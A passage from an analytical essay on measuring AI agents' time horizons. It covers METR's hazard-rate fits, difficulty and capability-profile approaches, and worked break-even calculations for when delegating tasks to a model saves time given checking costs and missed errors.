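A constant failure rate fits Claude Opus 4.5 much worse. It would put the model's 80% horizon at about 93 minutes, more than three times the 27 minutes that METR reported. The table extends both curves to higher success rates.

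| Success rate required | Constant failure rate | Logistic curve through METR's two figures |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| 80% | 93 minutes | 27 minutes |
| 90% | 44 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 99% | 4 minutes | 7 seconds |

The bottom row is an extrapolation, so neither figure is reliable. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could change the result a lot.

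Ord dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). Gus Hamilton had fitted a Weibull curve, in which the failure rate can rise or fall as a task goes on, and found that the rate fell for every model. The Weibull curve fits the data about as well as METR's, but its 99% horizon is only a twentieth as long. Ord concluded that horizons at 99%, a level he thinks much useful work requires, are "deeply uncertain". He was also puzzled by Claude Opus 4.5, because its good result at 50% and average result at 80% had led him to expect its curve to have a different shape from other models'.

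Hamilton's result could come from a mix of tasks with different constant failure rates, though it seems to suggest that a model becomes less likely to fail the further it gets into a task. Suppose a model has a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and never fails on the other half. It will succeed at 75% of one-hour tasks and about 50% of ten-hour tasks, whereas a single constant failure rate that gave 75% at one hour would give only 6% at ten hours. The overall failure rate therefore appears to fall sharply with length, even though the rate is constant on each kind of task.

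Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves a general version of this point. If tasks differ enough from one another, a horizon curve like Claude Opus 4.5's is compatible with failure rates that fall, stay constant or rise within each task. Repeated attempts can help distinguish these cases, because attempts at the same task tend to end the same way when tasks differ greatly. Using METR's repeated attempts, Zhao found no model whose failure rate clearly fell within tasks. For the five strongest models in the original data, the evidence suggested a rising rate. In METR's newer data, the result depended on whether METR had timed people doing the tasks or estimated how long they would take.

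Zhao's findings depend on several assumptions, including that attempts at the same task are independent. They also leave open whether models make more mistakes as a task goes on, or whether long tasks are harder for models than the extra time humans need would suggest. METR's data cannot settle this because each task appears at only one length.

Dividing a long task into shorter ones may not make it safer to give to a model. Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, is about 10.7 times its 80% horizon of 27 minutes. If a task at the 50% horizon were a chain of 27-minute tasks, each with an independent 80% chance of success, the model would complete the chain about 9% of the time, not 50%. The long tasks it completes must therefore consist mostly of steps it is very good at. A different five-hour task may divide into pieces that it is much worse at.

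### Tasks of the same length

METR reports that a model with a two-hour 50% horizon falls somewhere between having a 50% chance of success on each two-hour task, as people often assume, and always succeeding on half of them. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

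Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models. If success depended only on a task's length and the model's general ability, about 60% of the sets of repeated attempts should have been unanimous, with all attempts succeeding or all failing. The actual figure was 83%. On METR's tasks, models are therefore more like the earlier agent that always solves the same 80% of tasks than the one with an 80% chance on each. A user can predict the result of a second attempt much better from the first attempt than from the task's length.

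The time a task takes humans is a particularly poor guide to its difficulty for models when the task is short. Nguyen and Fithian replaced METR's straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve, which predicted held-out results better. The curve was almost flat between two and 30 minutes, so five-minute and 25-minute tasks were about equally hard for models. Raising a model's time horizon from three minutes to 30 minutes therefore takes much less progress than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

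Claude Opus 4.5's 80% horizon of 27 minutes lies at the edge of this flat stretch. If a model succeeds about 80% of the time on tasks of every length from two to 30 minutes, a small change in its success rate could move its 80% horizon from one end of that range to the other. This might help explain why the figure looked odd to Ord, though nobody has tested that.

The choice of tasks also moves the boundary. METR (2026) changed its task suite in January and re-estimated the horizons of the same models. GPT-5's rose by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%, while those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%.

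### Work outside METR's suite

METR treats any measurement above 16 hours on that suite as unreliable, and the strongest models have reached that limit. In November 2026 it published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But they kept improving rapidly at tasks that a computer can check, as Karpathy's account of training would predict.

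OpenAI's internal data also suggests that METR's trend overstates progress on ordinary work. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares extrapolations of the trend with data on how OpenAI's staff use models. From June to October, the 80% horizon on that work grew far more slowly than the extrapolations implied. This may be because real work is messier than METR's tasks, as Naam argues. Employees may also give better models harder assignments, which would hold down the measured horizon even as the models improved. Testing successive models on a fixed set of real assignments could help separate these explanations.

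For some kinds of work, longer tasks are not harder for models. The Center for AI Safety grouped the projects in the Remote Labor Index by how long freelancers had taken to complete them, and found that models' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly with length. On METR's tasks, by contrast, Claude Opus 4.5's curve puts its odds of success on a 32-hour task at a fifth of its odds on a two-hour task. A decline that steep would probably have been visible in the Remote Labor Index, even with few successes.

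The Center argues that the type of work matters more than its length. Current models fail at music transcription, which is quick for a skilled person, but they finish some digital art in minutes when a person would need hours. The Center therefore decided not to report time horizons for the index, though it thinks this may change as models improve.

On GDPval, however, Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did best on tasks that take up to two hours, and that success rates declined steadily as tasks got longer. Length may matter more there because most GDPval tasks end in a document, spreadsheet or set of slides, so a longer task mostly means more of the same work and more chances to go wrong. In a set of projects that mixes logos with 3D animations, differences between the types of work can outweigh the effect of length.

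Nguyen and Fithian cite two more cases in which the time humans need for a task poorly predicted whether models would succeed: METR's own attempt to measure horizons for understanding video, and a later study of a broad range of economically relevant tasks. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all valuable work. A firm should therefore use a horizon only for work that resembles the tasks used to measure it.

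### Difficulty as the axis

If human time is a poor measure of what makes a task hard for a model, we could try to order tasks by difficulty directly. Dhar and colleagues do this with an agent-characteristic curve, which gives a model's average success rate at each level of difficulty:

$$\psi_M(h) = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim Q \mid h(t)=h}\,[f_M(t)]$$

Here $h(t)$ is the difficulty of task $t$, which rises with the resources needed to solve it. As before, $f_M(t)$ is the model's performance and $Q$ is the task environment. A METR curve is the same kind of curve but uses human time instead of difficulty.

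A curve of success rate against task difficulty contains information that an average loses. If a model solves every task below a certain difficulty, a user can safely give it those tasks. If another model with the same average fails equally often at every difficulty, the user has to check all of its work.

Dhar and colleagues propose to measure generality by how tightly a model's successes cluster along the difficulty scale. They calculate the spread $S_M$ and take its reciprocal:

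$$\Gamma_M = \frac{1}{S_M}, \qquad S_M = \sqrt{\int_0^\infty \psi_M(h)\,\big(h-\bar{h}_M\big)^2\,dh}$$

where $\bar{h}_M$ is the average difficulty of the tasks the model solves. They regard a small spread as a sign of general ability, because it means that the model succeeds on the easier tasks and then declines cleanly.

A simple case shows that this measure cannot be right. Suppose a model solves every task up to difficulty $H$ and nothing harder. Then $\bar{h}_M = H/2$, and

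$$S_M^2 = \int_0^H \left(h-\tfrac{H}{2}\right)^2 dh = \frac{H^3}{12}, \qquad \Gamma_M = \sqrt{\frac{12}{H^3}}$$

A model with $H=2$ has a generality score of 1.22. A model with $H=4$ scores 0.43, although it solves everything the first model solves and many harder tasks. The score grows without limit as $H$ approaches zero, where a model can do almost nothing.

The formula goes wrong because it measures how far apart the solved tasks are, and a more capable model solves tasks over a wider range. It would be better to report the difficulty at which the model succeeds half the time and the distance between the difficulties at which it succeeds 80% and 20% of the time. In the example, the first number rises from 2 to 4 and the second is zero for both models, since each has a perfectly sharp boundary. A user would want the first number to be high and the second to be low.

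These numbers are useful only if people can judge difficulty before they see the model's results, and people often misjudge which tasks are harder for models. In 2024 Zhou and colleagues reported in *Nature* that larger and more heavily trained models had no range of easy questions in which they made no errors or in which people could reliably spot the errors. Models have improved greatly since then, so the study's error rates are out of date. But many models failed the car-wash question in 2026, though most people find it easy, and Bhatia's puzzle model solved scrambled boards but failed at nearly finished ones.

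### Matching abilities to tasks

In a third approach, an evaluator rates how much of each of several abilities a task requires, measures how much of each a model has, and compares the two. If a task requires skill at tracking objects and a model has little of it, we can predict failure even if the task is short and looks easy.

*Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, August 2026) applied this idea to jobs. It gives the example of a high jumper. Knowing that she cleared 85% of her attempts is little help in predicting the next one unless we know how high the bars were, but knowing that she can clear two metres is enough to predict that she will fail at three.

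To find the height of each "bar", Prunty and colleagues collected about 19,500 questions from existing benchmarks. Two language models rated, from 0 to 5, how much each question required each of 18 abilities. The researchers dropped two abilities on which the raters disagreed and merged the other 16 into eight, because questions that required one ability often required others too.

They then estimated each AI system's ability $c_k$ on every dimension $k$ from the questions it got right. For a question with demand $D_k$, the system has a margin $m_k = c_k - D_k$. Its probability of success is

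$$p = \sigma\!\left(\alpha - \log\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{-m_k}\right)\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability, $K$ is the number of abilities the question uses, and $\alpha$ sets the overall level. This way of combining the margins gives extra weight to the weakest one. Suppose $\alpha$ is zero and a question uses two abilities. If the system has a margin of 3 on one and −1 on the other, the formula gives a 42% chance of success. If strengths could fully make up for weaknesses, the average margin of 1 would give 73%.

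Prunty and colleagues tested six systems from Google and OpenAI, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and o4-mini. All six had similar profiles, strongest on knowledge of facts, language and social understanding, and weakest on tracking objects and reasoning about how to use them. The largest differences between systems were in planning and in combining information. On planning, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.25 and the next best system 2.37.

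For the other half of the comparison, 410 employees each chose their five most important work activities. For each activity, they divided 100 points among the five abilities they thought mattered most. Multiplying these weights by an AI system's abilities, on a logarithmic scale, gives a score for how well the system suits the activity.

Prunty and colleagues acknowledge that the score does not locate a boundary. Employees rated how important an ability was, not how much of it the work demands. Language is important for both a short email and a contract, but the contract requires far more language skill. The score can therefore suggest that one system suits an activity better than another, but it does not give the probability that either will succeed.

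It can also hide a weakness that would make a system fail. Suppose language has 90% of the weight for an activity and object tracking has 10%. System X has an ability of 100 in language and 1 in tracking, and system Y has 50 in both. Their combined scores are $100^{0.9} \times 1^{0.1} \approx 63$ and 50, so X looks more suitable. But if one essential step requires a tracking ability of 20, X will fail at it and Y will not. Prunty and colleagues describe settings of their formula that penalise a weak ability more heavily, but the user has to know when to choose them.

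The evidence for the method is so far mostly internal. Prunty and colleagues simulated 20 systems with known abilities, and their analysis recovered the shape of the ability profiles well (correlation 0.92). However, they generated the simulated answers with the same formula they used to analyse them, and they left to future work whether real tasks combine abilities that way. Their benchmark also contained few very demanding questions, so it would be poor at finding the upper limits of a strong system.

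Even so, a profile of abilities can explain combinations of results that a single scale of task length cannot, such as a model completing a 30-hour programming project but failing to transcribe a three-minute song. The profile's accuracy depends on whether it includes the ability that the model lacks, and for a new kind of task nobody may know what that ability is.

### The success rate at which delegation pays

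For someone delegating work, the success rate that matters is the one at which using the model costs less than doing without it. A 50% rate has no special importance for them. METR chose it as its main measure because it is the easiest to estimate.

Suppose a person gives a task to a model, checks the result, and does the task by hand if the result is wrong. Let $c_m$ be the cost of running the model, $c_r$ the cost of checking and $c_h$ the cost of doing the task by hand. If checking catches every error, delegation is worthwhile when

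$$c_m + c_r + (1-p)\,c_h < c_h, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p > \frac{c_m+c_r}{c_h}$$

If a task takes two hours by hand, and delegating it to a model takes six minutes' worth of computing and half an hour of checking, the break-even success rate is $(6+30)/120 = 30\%$. A model that fails at two out of three such tasks can still save time. If checking takes as long as doing the work, delegation never saves time, however good the model is, unless the user skips some of the checks.

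Now suppose that checking misses some errors. If a share $s$ of the model's failures gets through and each one costs $L$, the condition becomes

$$p > 1 - \frac{c_h - c_m - c_r}{(1-s)\,c_h + s\,L}$$

If one error in ten goes undetected and wastes 1,200 minutes, the break-even success rate is $1 - 84/228 \approx 63\%$. The model has to succeed more than twice as often as before, even though the other nine errors require only an ordinary redo.

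In this example, if nobody checks the model's work, each failure loses 1,200 minutes, and the model has to succeed about 90% of the time to be worth using. Checking its work still saves time until the success rate passes about 97%.

To combine these thresholds with a time horizon, we assume that all costs grow in proportion to task length, so the break-even rates stay the same, and that Claude Opus 4.5's curve on METR's original suite applies to this work.

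| Arrangement | Success rate needed | Longest task worth delegating |
|---|---|---|
| Checking catches every error | 30% | about 20 hours |
| One error in ten gets through and costs ten times the task | 63% | just under 2 hours |
| Nobody checks, and every error costs ten times the task | 90% | about 6 minutes |

The model is the same in all three rows. The 20-hour figure is beyond the range METR considers reliable, and the six-minute figure depends heavily on the shape of the curve, since a constant failure rate would make it about 40 minutes. But the pattern does not depend on the exact numbers. Practical value extends far beyond the 50% boundary when people can check work easily and thoroughly, but ends well short of it when errors are serious and easy to miss.

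### The costs in GDPval

Patwardhan and colleagues did a similar calculation with measured times. On the 220 published GDPval tasks, experts needed 404 minutes on average to do the work themselves and 109 minutes to review a model's version. The model's time adds only a few minutes, so the break-even success rate is about 28%.

The results for OpenAI's models agree with this threshold. GPT-4o, with a win rate of 12.5%, would have made the experts slower, because they would usually have reviewed its work and then done the task anyway. At 29.1%, o4-mini would have about broken even, with a 2% gain in speed. GPT-5, at 39.0%, would have made the experts 12% faster. Ignoring review time and quality, GPT-5 was 90 times as fast as an expert, so including them removed nearly all of that apparent gain.

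GPT-5's gain rose to 39% when the expert could ask for new versions until one was good enough, but Patwardhan and colleagues assumed that every new attempt had the same chance of success. If GPT-5 always fails at certain tasks, as it did on METR's, each new attempt at those tasks would waste a review.

The definition of success may matter more than any of these costs. The calculation counts GPT-5's work as usable only when it beats the expert's, but a client may accept slightly worse work. When other experts examined the tasks GPT-5 had lost, they rated only about 29% of its work on them as bad or catastrophic. They considered most of the rest acceptable but weaker, and sometimes preferred it. If everything except the bad and catastrophic work is usable, GPT-5's success rate rises from 39% to about 82%, and an expert works more than twice as fast with it as without it.

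The analysis leaves out the harm from serious errors that reviewers miss, a limitation Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge. Experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's losses, or just under 2% of all its tasks, as catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud. If reviewers missed one catastrophe in ten, about one task in 550 would end in an undetected catastrophe. At GPT-5's original rate of 39%, delegation saved 44 minutes per task, so the savings would disappear if each undetected catastrophe did harm equivalent to more than about 400 hours of work. Many errors in medicine or law could do that much harm, but few errors in a sales presentation would.

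On harder work, the cost of running the model can matter too. Claude Fable 5 has a 15.8% success rate on the Remote Labor Index, so a client who would otherwise pay the median price of $200 gains only if running the model and checking its work together cost less than about $32, far below the model's $150 budget. At the 41.3% reported for Claude Fable 5.2, that limit rises to about $83, which may still not cover the computing bill and an hour of a professional's time to check the work.

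### What it is worth to know the boundary

All these thresholds assume that the user delegates every task of a given kind. Someone who can tell in advance which tasks the model will fail saves much more time. Suppose the model succeeds on 80% of one half of the two-hour tasks and on none of the other half, an average of 40%. If the user delegates everything and catches every error, she spends 108 minutes per task on average and saves 12. If she delegates only the half the model is good at, she spends an average of 90 minutes per task and saves 30.

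The model has the same ability in both cases, so the extra 18 minutes come entirely from the user knowing where the boundary is. This is why Prunty and colleagues argue that a weaker system with predictable failures can be more useful than a stronger one that fails unpredictably. In this example, a model that succeeded on 50% of tasks of every kind would save 24 minutes per task, less than the weaker model saves for a user who knows its limits.

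A time horizon would not help her find the good half if both halves took people two hours. She could compare the abilities that the two kinds of task require, or try some of each. If the model fails all five tasks she tries from one half, she has spent three hours on computing and checking, which she recovers after delegating three tasks from the other half. These trials are worth the time if she will do the same sort of work many times, but for a task she will do only once, she has to rely on the model's record on other tasks.
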